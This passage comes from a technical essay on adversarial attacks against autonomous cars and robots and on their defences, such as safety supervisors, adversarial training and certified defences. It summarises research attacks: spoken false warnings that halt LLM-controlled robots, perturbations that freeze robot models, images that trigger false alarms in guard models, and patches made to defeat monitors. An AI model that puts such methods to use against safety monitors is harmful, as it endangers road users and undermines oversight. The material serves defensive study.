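The panel on the truck already lets the attacker force a stop. Without the panel, the camera network would report the truck, and the planner could slow down gently and change lanes. With the panel, the supervisor brakes, and the car stops safely behind the truck. The planner's description of the road still omits the truck, so the planner keeps issuing commands to drive straight ahead, and the supervisor keeps the brakes on. Unless someone intervenes, the car may stay there for as long as the panel works.

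Attackers can also use obstacles that do not exist, like the phantoms in Ganiuly and colleagues' simulations. Planners can cause the same problem without a supervisor. *Too Afraid to Drive* (2022) examines driving planners so cautious that an attacker can make the car stop permanently, and notes that production vehicles from several companies had already been overcautious without any attack.

Making robots less cautious is not a simple remedy for forced stops. *Semantic Denial of Service in LLM-controlled robots* (Steinberg and Gal, 2026) studies household robots that receive transcripts of nearby speech. The attacker needs no knowledge of the model and only has to play a short safety warning through a loudspeaker. In simulated decisions by four models, "robot must stop immediately" halted the robot in 33.9% of cases, averaged over all models and defences.

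False warnings worked better when the robot could not check them. A warning about motor overheating stopped the robot in 10.9% of cases, but a warning about an approaching child stopped it in 2.0%, probably because the camera image showed no child. Two different warnings worked better than the same warning given twice, since the models treated them as independent evidence.

Steinberg and Gal tried several sets of instructions to make the models more sceptical. Every set that reduced false stops also made the robot less responsive to real hazards. A genuine warning and a false one can use the same words, so no rule based only on the words can tell them apart. The robot needs other evidence, such as a temperature sensor in the motor or a microphone channel reserved for authenticated operators.

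An attacker with white-box access can also stop the learned layer directly. *FreezeVLA* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025) made small changes to camera images so that three robot models stopped producing movements, whatever instruction the user gave. The attack changed each pixel by at most 4 of 255 levels and worked in 76.2% of cases on average. A motionless arm breaks no rule about collisions and can look like a robot on standby. A supervisor with a time limit could raise an alarm but could not finish the task.

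### When stopping is dangerous

Stopping is a good fallback only if the machine is safe where it stops. Suppose the attacker makes the supervised car brake on an empty road, with another car following 15 metres behind at the same speed of 15 metres per second. The supervised car stops in 15 metres, so the driver behind has 30 metres in which to stop. If that driver takes 1.5 seconds to react, the second car covers 22.5 metres before it starts to brake. Braking just as hard over the remaining 7.5 metres, it hits the first car at

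√(15² − 2 × 7.5 × 7.5) ≈ 10.6 metres per second,

or 38 kilometres an hour. The supervised car has still not collided with a stationary obstacle, so its safety property holds.

A stopped car can also endanger people who are not on the same road. In July 2026, the US road safety regulator, NHTSA, reported a clear pattern of driverless cars interfering with first responders. Some of the cars had blocked the paths of ambulances and firefighters, according to Claims Journal's *Companies Must Address Self-Driving Car Interference With Emergency Vehicles, NHTSA Says* (2026). NHTSA did not attribute this to attacks, but an attacker who can stop a car at a chosen place could block emergency vehicles on purpose.

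A single cause can stop many cars at once. When a power cut darkened traffic lights across San Francisco in December 2025, Waymo's robotaxis stopped in the middle of streets with their hazard lights flashing (Mijares Torres, *Waymos froze, blocked traffic during San Francisco power outage*, 2025). The cars could treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, and they passed more than 7,000 dark signals that Saturday, but they sometimes requested confirmation first. According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), a spike in these requests created a backlog, and the delayed responses added to the congestion.

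Cautious requests that cause little trouble when they come from one car can therefore overwhelm the people who answer them for a whole fleet. If they can handle 40 requests a minute and 60 arrive, the queue grows by 20 every minute. According to a commentary from Stanford CIS, a research centre on internet law, some of the robotaxis were also blocking each other, so it could matter which car moved first. Nobody attacked the cars in San Francisco, but an attacker could look for a similar trigger that affects many cars at once.

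An aeroplane cannot stop in the air, so its fallback has to keep it flying. The F-16 system that saved the unconscious pilot rolled the wings level and climbed, which is safe only if nothing is above the aircraft. A multirotor drone can hover, but only until its battery runs out. The designer of any fallback has to state where and for how long it is safe, and an attacker will try to trigger it outside those limits.

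### Learned supervisors and false alarms

If the supervisor is itself a neural network, the attacker has another way to trigger the fallback. The best evidence comes from guard models, which screen images and text before they reach an AI system and block anything they classify as unsafe. Most research on attacking guard models is about getting harmful content past them. Shi, Yin and colleagues (2026) instead made four guard models classify harmless photographs as unsafe in *The Boy Who Cried Wolf*.

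The attacker knows the guard's weights and posts altered photographs online. When other people include these photographs in ordinary requests, the guard rejects the requests. The attacker cannot know what those people will write, so Shi and colleagues tested each photograph with realistic requests they had not used to make it. With changes of up to 16 of 255 steps per pixel, the guards rejected the altered photographs about 76% to 86% of the time, depending on the guard and the image collection. They rejected almost none of the originals.

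Simple filters were only a partial defence. At half the attack budget, the success rate against one guard was 78.4%. Compressing the images reduced it to 71.2%, and averaging neighbouring pixels, the most effective filter, reduced it to 61.4%.

The altered images rarely worked on a guard other than the one they were made for. Across all pairs of guards, the success rate was below 4%. A service could therefore use two guards and reject a request only if both classified it as unsafe. This would prevent most of these false alarms, but harmful content would get through if either guard missed it. An attacker who knew both guards' weights could also try to design an image that triggers both, which Shi and colleagues did not test.

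The attack on guard models uses the same projected gradient descent that works on perception networks, so it probably applies to learned supervisors for cars and robots too. A false alarm there could cause a sudden stop on a motorway, which does more harm than a rejected request. The LiDAR detector in Perception Simplex can also raise false alarms, but an attacker has to change what the LiDAR measures to cause one.

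### Adding the task to the supervisor's job

A supervisor could prevent a diversion like JackZebra's by checking the car's position against an authorised route. Suppose satellite positions are accurate to 5 metres, and the supervisor reacts when the measured position is more than 10 metres from the route. It will then react by the time the car's actual position is 15 metres from the route. A car that wrongly turns onto a road at right angles to the route and travels at 10 metres per second covers that distance in 1.5 seconds. The victims in the JackZebra tests already had satellite receivers. Sun and colleagues suggest comparing vision with maps, satellite positions and inertial sensors over longer stretches of driving.

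The check itself is simple, but it needs information that a collision supervisor can do without.

| New trusted input | What an attacker could do by falsifying it |
|---|---|
| Authorised route | Send the car anywhere with apparent permission |
| Map | Make the wrong road appear to be the right one |
| Position | Hide a diversion, or stop a car that is on its route |
| Key for signing routes | Issue new routes at will |

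Position is probably the weakest of these, because satellite signals come from outside the car and an attacker can imitate them. Inertial sensors and wheel rotation give a second estimate, but its error grows with the distance driven.

The car also needs a new route when a road is closed, and someone with authority has to approve it. AuthGuard-R requires a newly signed mission for this. A car that had to wait for approval at every closed road would be easy to stop with a few traffic cones, and a large closure could produce the same kind of backlog as the San Francisco power cut.

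Each extra rule also adds a condition under which the supervisor will stop the car. Schneider points out that when several monitors work together, any one of them can halt the system. If the collision check stops the car needlessly on one trip in 1,000 and the route check does so on two in 1,000, the car will stop needlessly on about three trips in 1,000. An attacker who wants to force a stop can target whichever check is easier to trigger.

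A diverted car is not about to hit anything, so the supervisor has time to respond to a wrong turn without an emergency stop. It can send the planner a correction, alert the passenger and the operator, or have the car pull over. Pulling over is safer than stopping in a traffic lane, but the car has to find the edge of the road and a free space beside it. If the supervisor gets this information from the learned layer, it again depends on unverified outputs, as in Synergistic Simplex.

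Designers can limit some of the damage by keeping the route check separate from the collision check. Schneider recommends building a policy from simple rules that different components can enforce, so that each rule depends only on the component that enforces it. If the route check can ask the car to slow down but can never release the brakes, a false position cannot make the car hit the truck. A false position can still make the car stop in front of other traffic, so the route check should not be able to brake hard.

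## Designing and testing defences under this threat model

A company that wants to protect the car in the example can harden the camera network so that the panel no longer hides the truck. It can also assume that some panel will always hide the truck, and improve the parts that stop the car anyway. Most research on defences comes from computer vision in general. Lopez Pellicer, Angelov and Suri reviewed 115 papers on defences in *Securing (Vision-Based) Autonomous Systems*, and only 33 dealt specifically with autonomous systems.

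Hardening needs no second sensor and has benefits that a supervisor cannot provide. If the camera network recognises the truck, the car can slow down gently and change lanes, whereas the supervisor can only stop it. A hardened network may also recognise a pedestrian who is about to step into the road, which the supervisor's guarantee does not cover.

Containment does not require defenders to predict what the attacker will print. Feng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) recommend runtime assurance and hardware safeguards that block unsafe commands while a robot is operating (*From bits to atoms*). Tsai, Abrar and Hariri (2026) write that adversarial training and certified defences often need a lot of computing power and work only against particular attacks (*Security and Resilience in Autonomous Vehicles*).

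Tsai and colleagues propose a verified fallback module that takes over when a detector finds abnormal behaviour in the main module. This contains attacks less well than Perception Simplex, because a panel that hides a truck by making the network report an ordinary empty road might not look abnormal to the detector. A supervisor that measures the road itself will still find the truck.

### Training on attacks

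In adversarial training, engineers attack the network while they train it. They look for weights *θ* that

minimise E[max *L*(*f*(*x* + *δ*; *θ*), *y*)],

where *y* is the correct answer, *L* measures the network's error, and the maximum is over every change *δ* within the attack budget. The attack raises the error and the training then lowers it.

Li, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *PBCAT*, trained detectors this way to resist patches and patterned clothing. Each training image combined faint noise across the whole image, of up to 4 of 255 steps, with a much stronger patch on about half of the objects. They cut each patch into 64 pieces and kept only the half with the largest gradients. Training on patches alone gave almost no protection against patterned clothing.

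They then attacked the finished detector with full knowledge of it. They measured average precision, a score out of 100 that reflects both missed objects and false detections. With a patch on each person, the finished detector scored 77.6, compared with 37.3 for an ordinary detector. With two kinds of patterned clothing, the score rose from 0.2 to 60.2 and from 0.3 to 56.4. Ten defences that did not use adversarial training all scored 6.0 or less against the clothing. On unaltered photographs, the finished detector scored 95.4, slightly below the ordinary detector's 96.2.

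This is a large improvement, but a score of 60 still leaves an attacker many chances to succeed. The benefit also depends on the type of detector. A second type scored only 26.0 against one of the clothing patterns. Most of the tests used digital images, and none measured whether a car would have stopped.

An attacker can respond to adversarial training by making a new patch. In *Higher-Order Adversarial Patches for Real-Time Object Detectors*, Bayer, Becker and colleagues (2026) repeated this exchange for up to five rounds with YOLOv10, a recent detector. Training on only the latest patch protected the detector poorly. Including all the earlier patches helped, but Bayer and colleagues concluded that adversarial training alone was not enough.

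Engineers can also build a network whose output cannot change quickly. A network *g* has Lipschitz constant *K* if

‖*g*(*x* + *δ*) − *g*(*x*)‖ ≤ *K*‖*δ*‖

for every image and every change, so a small change to the image can have only a limited effect. Lébé, Prudent and colleagues (2026), in *LipSSD*, applied this limit to most of an object detector. Combined with adversarial training, it improved average precision by up to 15 points on attacks that the training had not included. They left the part that positions the boxes unconstrained and did not prove that the detector would find any particular object.

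### Proofs for individual images

A certified defence comes with a proof that no attack within a stated budget can succeed on a particular image. For patches, the usual method covers different parts of the image in turn, with masks large enough that at least one hides the whole patch. The attacker has no influence on that masked copy, because it is identical to the clean image under the same mask.

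*Toward Patch Robustness Certification and Detection for Deep Learning Systems* (Zhou, Wei and colleagues, 2025) presents HiCert, a method that gives a warning if any masked copy of an image gets a different label from the full image, or the same label with low confidence. *MRCert* (Zhou, Wei and colleagues, 2026) addresses the harder problem of recovering the correct label and compares its method with an earlier one, PatchCURE.

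The table gives the main results and those for PBCAT. ImageNet is a collection of photographs in 1,000 categories. The certified figures are percentages of all test images, and the PBCAT figures are average precision against the attacks the researchers tried.

| Defence and task | Attack budget | No attack | Under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| PatchCURE, correct label on ImageNet | One patch, 2% of the image | 81.4 | 53.4 certified |
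| MRCert, correct label on ImageNet | One patch, 0.5% of the image | 81.3 | 57.8 certified |
| MRCert, correct label on ImageNet | One patch, 2% of the image | 81.3 | 39.5 certified |
| HiCert, alarm on ImageNet | One patch, 2% of the image | 82.5 | 82.0 certified |
| HiCert, alarm on traffic signs | One patch, 2% of the image | 97.5 | 91.7 certified |
| PBCAT, finding people | One patch on each person | 95.4 | 77.6 measured |
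| PBCAT, finding people | Patterned clothing | 92.5 | 56.4 to 60.2 measured |

Despite its seemingly near-perfect figures, HiCert raised a false alarm on 48.6% of the clean ImageNet photographs that the network had classified correctly. A simpler masking method certified only 69.3% of images but had a false alarm rate of 16.0%. If each alarm made a car brake, HiCert would cause many unnecessary stops. *Adversarial Detection for Pre-trained Classifiers via Lipschitz-Margin Analysis with Certification* (2026) presents a method with a similar trade-off for faint changes across an image. The method refuses every attack within the budget but also refuses some clean images.

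PatchCURE certified more clean images than MRCert, but a car in use has to classify images without information on whether they are clean. The researchers also attacked 500 ImageNet photographs with the smaller patch. Among the photographs whose labels the attack changed, PatchCURE could certify none, while MRCert certified the correct label for 35.1%. MRCert took 34 hours on one graphics card to certify the 50,000 images in the ImageNet validation set. That is about 2.4 seconds per image, during which the car in the example travels 37 metres.

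The budgets are also small compared with what an attacker can print. If the back of a truck is 2.5 metres wide and 3 metres high and fills the image, a square covering 2% of the image is about 39 centimetres wide, so the certificates do not cover a panel one metre wide.

All the certified figures are for classifiers, which give one label to a whole image. Detectors are harder to certify because they must also locate an unknown number of objects. *A Survey of Adversarial Defenses in Vision-based Systems* (2025) describes an earlier method, ObjectSeeker, which uses masks to certify some detections against patches that hide objects, and lowers ordinary performance by about 1%. But Li and colleagues note that certified methods for detectors are slow and still work only for very small changes. The detection task in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*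 (2025) used a cut-down network and images of 52 by 52 pixels.

### From an attack budget to a safety margin

*GUARDIAN* (Rober, Rose and How, 2026) combines a supervisor with the idea of an attack budget, taken from hardening. The machine has no separate LiDAR detector, and its safety filter relies on a neural network's estimate of the machine's position. This would normally make the network part of the trusted computing base. *GUARDIAN* replaces unconditional trust in the network with a limit on how wrong its estimate can be.

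It does this in three steps, which it repeats every time it receives an image:

1. **From the image to the estimate.** The attacker can change each pixel by at most *ε*, so the true image is within *ε* of the one received. Verification software calculates the lowest and highest estimates, *l* and *u*, that the network could produce from any image in that range.
2. **From the estimate to the true state.** The network makes errors even on unaltered images. If these are never larger than *e*, the true state lies between *l* − *e* and *u* + *e*.
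3. **From the state to the command.** The filter checks the proposed command for every state in that range. If the machine would stay recoverable in every case, the filter lets the command through. Otherwise, it chooses the command with the best worst-case result.

The first step is easy for the earlier two-pixel classifier, whose score was 3*x*₁ − 2*x*₂ − 0.6. If each pixel can change by up to 0.1, the score can change by at most 0.3 + 0.2 = 0.5. A deep network is not linear, so the software finds one linear function that is always below the network's output over the allowed range of inputs and another that is always above it. The resulting limits are safe but may be wider than necessary.

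Suppose a network estimates the distance to the truck as 18 metres. The software calculates that any image within the budget would give an estimate between 15.5 and 20.5 metres, and the network's ordinary error is at most 0.5 metres, so the truck is between 15 and 21 metres away. The car needs 15 metres to stop, ignoring the short delay before the brakes act, so the filter has to brake now. With an error bound of 3 metres, the filter brakes 3 metres earlier than it would if the estimate were exact.

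This margin limits the car's speed. If the supervisor could first detect the truck at about 21.1 metres, as in the Perception Simplex simulations, an error of 3 metres would lower the highest safe speed from 17.7 to 16.4 metres per second, and an error of 10 metres would lower it to 12.8. Hardening can therefore reduce the speed lost to containment, because a network whose output changes less under attack needs a smaller margin.

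#### The experiments

Rober and colleagues simulated an aircraft taxiing at 5 metres per second on a runway whose edges were 10 metres from the centreline. A network estimated the aircraft's position and heading from images of 8 by 16 pixels. The attacker could change each pixel by up to 0.021, or about 5 of 255 steps if pixel values run from 0 to 1.

The filter kept the aircraft on the runway during an attack that otherwise steered it off. The researchers also simulated 100,000 paths consistent with the images, and all of them stayed on the runway. Each calculation took about 0.032 seconds, well within the 0.1 seconds between commands.

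In a second test, a vehicle estimated its position from its distances to four landmarks. An ordinary filter that treated the estimate as exact let the vehicle leave its permitted area, but GUARDIAN kept it inside. The vehicle was easier to deceive in some places than in others because of how the landmarks were arranged, and GUARDIAN was more conservative only in those places. A fixed margin would have to be large enough for the worst place, and it would apply everywhere.

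The proof assumes that one direction of control is safe for every state in the range, as braking is when a stationary truck is ahead. It also covers only one control input at a time, and the computation needed to find the recoverable states grows exponentially with the number of variables that describe the machine.

The verification software would have to allow every pixel that a printed panel covers to take any value, whereas the taxiing test involved only faint changes. The range of possible distances might then be so wide that the car could hardly move. *Perception with Guarantees* (2026) describes guarantees for an object's position and orientation from an image alone as largely unexplored.

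#### When the attack exceeds the budget

GUARDIAN takes *ε* as given and cannot check it. If an attacker exceeds it, the true distance may lie outside the calculated range. Suppose the filter allows for an error of 3 metres but the actual error is 8. When the estimate is 18 metres and the filter brakes, the truck is only 10 metres away. The car hits it at

√(15² − 2 × 7.5 × 10) ≈ 8.7 metres per second,

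or 31 kilometres an hour. Even an error of 4 metres, just one more than the filter allows for, would cause a collision at about 14 kilometres an hour.

Rober and colleagues did not test this case. In one experiment they doubled the strength of the attack, but they also gave the filter the new limit. GUARDIAN remained safe, while three other filters failed.

Attackers can exceed a patch-size budget by printing a larger patch. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *A Single Set of Adversarial Clothes Breaks Multiple Defense Methods*, tested this on a defence that limits unusually strong signals inside the network. Against a standard patch, the defence raised average precision from 37% to at least 53%. When they made the patch 1.5 times as wide and optimised it against the defence, the benefit disappeared.

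Zhang and colleagues then printed a pattern on a shirt and trousers and filmed two people wearing them. The clothes hid the wearer from an undefended detector in 96% of images, and in more than 64% of images when the detector used any one of nine defences. The same pattern worked against all nine because they had optimised it against several defended detectors at once.

A separate LiDAR supervisor would limit the damage in the example. If the car braked based on the shorter of the two distances measured by the camera and the LiDAR, an 8-metre camera error would not cause a collision as long as the LiDAR was correct.

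### Where to put the effort first

Suppose an attacker makes 1,000 attempts to crash a car, each time using a panel against the camera and a laser against the LiDAR. The panel works in 90% of attempts and the laser in 20%, and the two succeed independently. The car crashes if both work, and the supervisor forces it to stop if only the panel works.

| Improvement | Collisions | Forced stops |
|---|---|---|
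| None | 180 | 720 |
| Harden the network, so the panel works in 60% | 120 | 480 |
| Protect the LiDAR, so the laser works in 5% | 45 | 855 |
| Both | 30 | 570 |

These rates are invented, and a large enough improvement to the network could prevent more collisions than a small improvement to the LiDAR. But the attacker in this threat model has the weights and may find a panel that fools the network almost every time. The designer should therefore assume that the panel always works, which makes the collision rate equal to the rate at which the attacker defeats the supervisor.

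The designer should protect the supervisor's sensors and command path first. An attacker who can block the brake command does not need to fool perception with a laser. The designer also needs sensors that are hard to deceive at the same time, and enough of them to meet the sparse observability condition.

The next functions to defend are those the supervisor does not cover, including recognising moving pedestrians and traffic lights, and finding lanes. If an attack on one of them succeeds, nothing downstream corrects the error. Adversarial training is most useful for these functions, and PBCAT's results are encouraging because they concern people in patterned clothing, whom the supervisor may not detect in time. Some of these functions could also have their own supervisor, such as a route check against diversion.

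Functions that the supervisor covers, such as detecting stationary obstacles, can be hardened last, because hardening them mainly reduces forced stops. Fewer forced stops may still be worth a lot to a robotaxi company, and on a fast road they also protect people in the vehicles behind. If the supervisor uses the network's lane boundaries, as in Synergistic Simplex, the lane detector becomes the first priority because it is then part of the trusted computing base.

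### Testing against an attacker who knows the defence

Defences tested only against attackers unaware of them have often failed later against attacks designed with the defence in mind. In the HiCert study, Zhou and colleagues make this point about defences without a proof. For example, the defence that Zhang and colleagues tested kept average precision above 60% against enlarged patches made for an undefended detector, but patches of the same size made for the defended detector removed the defence's benefit.

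For a supervised car, the test attacker should know the supervisor's rules as well as the network's weights. That includes the height at which the LiDAR detector is certain to find an obstacle, the distance at which the supervisor brakes, and the conditions under which it releases the brakes. The attacker then solves

maximise E[impact speed] over *p*,

where *p* is the panel and E is the average over many complete approaches in closed loop.

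This can produce quite different panels from the usual objective of hiding the truck in as many frames as possible. Against Perception Simplex, the most harmful panel might let the network detect the truck in every third frame, so that the supervisor keeps releasing the brakes. An attacker who maximised missed detections would reject that panel.

If a driving simulator does not provide a useful gradient for impact speed, the testers can replace abrupt decisions with smooth approximations, as Bouzidi and colleagues did for path selection, or search by trial and error. If they try only one method and find no successful attack, the method may have missed one that exists. They should also increase the panel's size beyond the stated budget to find out how quickly the protection breaks down.

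Feng and colleagues call for interactive, closed-loop tests of robots' safeguards. The results should list collisions, forced stops and diversions separately. Suppose that in 100 attacked approaches, one design has no collisions and 60 forced stops, and another has 6 collisions and 10 forced stops. A single failure rate would be 60% for the first and 16% for the second, although most people would rather ride in the first. Testers also need to run approaches without an attack, to count the stops the defence causes on its own.

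If a car has no collisions in ten independent runs, the true collision rate could still be about 26%. It takes about 300 runs without a collision to show, with 95% confidence, that the rate is below 1%. Even then, the result applies only to the attack the testers used, and a better attacker may find another.

### What vehicle rules require

Three engineering standards cover different parts of the problem. ISO 26262 deals with malfunctioning electronics, ISO 21448 with systems that work as designed but cannot cope with their surroundings, and ISO/SAE 21434 with cybersecurity. A panel that hides a truck fits neither of the last two neatly, because nothing in the car malfunctions but someone has caused the error on purpose.

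UN Regulation No. 155 makes cybersecurity a condition for approving new vehicle types in the countries that apply it. According to *UN R155 compliance*, by the security company VicOne, the manufacturer needs a risk assessment, proportionate countermeasures, tests, and ways to detect and respond to attacks. The regulation's text on EUR-Lex, the European Union's legal database, defines a threat broadly as "a potential cause of an unwanted incident", which could include a printed panel. But it defines cybersecurity as protection from cyber threats to electrical or electronic components, so a manufacturer might argue that a panel on someone else's truck does not threaten a component.

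The Vehicle Certification Agency, the UK's approval authority, explains in *Cyber Security and Software Updating* that the manufacturer must also identify risks from its suppliers and pass security requirements on to the suppliers concerned. This is important for a supervisor whose LiDAR, brakes and processor may come from three companies.

In June 2026, a UN forum adopted the first global rules for fully automated driving (UN News, *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles*, 2026), including UN Regulation No. 185. Manufacturers must present a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that the system does not pose an unreasonable risk (Connected Automated Driving, *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles*, 2026). A companion technical regulation requires tests in simulation, on tracks and on real roads, and monitoring after the vehicles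 enter service (summarised in GlobalAutoRegs, *ADS*, 2026).

The summaries of these rules do not mention a standard form for stating what an attacker can do and which parts the manufacturer trusts. A manufacturer could write one such statement and use it in both the cybersecurity risk assessment and the safety case. The safety case would then include the panel even if lawyers disagreed about whether it was a cyber threat.

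### A threat statement for the car and the truck

The following statement uses the figures from the example and assumes one change to Perception Simplex: the supervisor keeps braking until the car has stopped.

| Item | Statement |
|---|---|
| Safety property | At up to 15 metres per second, on a straight, level, dry road in clear air, the car does not hit a stationary, upright obstacle at least 0.75 metres high that is in its lane when the car is 21 metres away. |
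| Attacker's goal | Make the car hit the truck. |
| Knowledge | Everything about the camera network, the planner and the supervisor, except secret keys. |
| Reach | The outer surface of the truck. |
| Budget | One printed panel of any colours, up to the full size of the truck's back, which does not change during the approach. |
| Learned layer | May fail to report the truck in any or all frames. |
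| Trusted parts | Supervisor code, LiDAR, clock, fallback controller, command path, brakes, configuration and updates. |
| Excluded attacks | False laser pulses, mirrors and other surfaces that disturb the LiDAR, access to the car or its network, and malicious updates. |
| Excluded outcomes | Forced stops, diversion, collisions from behind, collisions with moving obstacles, and collisions with a truck that the learned layer reports but the planner ignores. |

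The limit on the panel's size can be generous because the guarantee does not depend on the camera network. A defence that relied on hardening the network would need a much tighter limit. Each trusted part needs its own evidence.

| Trusted part | What the manufacturer assumes | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Supervisor code | It finds the truck and brakes, and the learned layer cannot alter it | Proof of the detection step, tests of the rest, attempts to break in from the learned layer's computer |
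| LiDAR | Distances are correct and new scans arrive ten times a second | Measurements on dark, shiny and patterned surfaces, and in poor weather |
| Clock | Old scans never pass as new | Tests with delayed and repeated scans |
| Fallback controller | It requests full braking | Track tests from 15 metres per second |
| Command path | Nothing can block or weaken the brake command | Tests with forged and excessive messages on the car's network |
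| Brakes | The car slows by at least 7.5 metres per second squared | Stopping distances with a full load and worn tyres |
| Configuration | The settings match the car | Signed settings, compared with measured braking |
| Updates | Only authorised engineers can change the supervisor | Control of signing keys, and attestation before each journey |

The exclusion of false laser pulses is the hardest to justify. Sato and colleagues have hidden a pedestrian from a LiDAR-based detector at 60 kilometres an hour. If the manufacturer cannot show that its own LiDAR resists this attack, it should add false laser pulses to the attacker's capabilities in the threat model. The supervisor would then need additional range sensors or have to drive more slowly.
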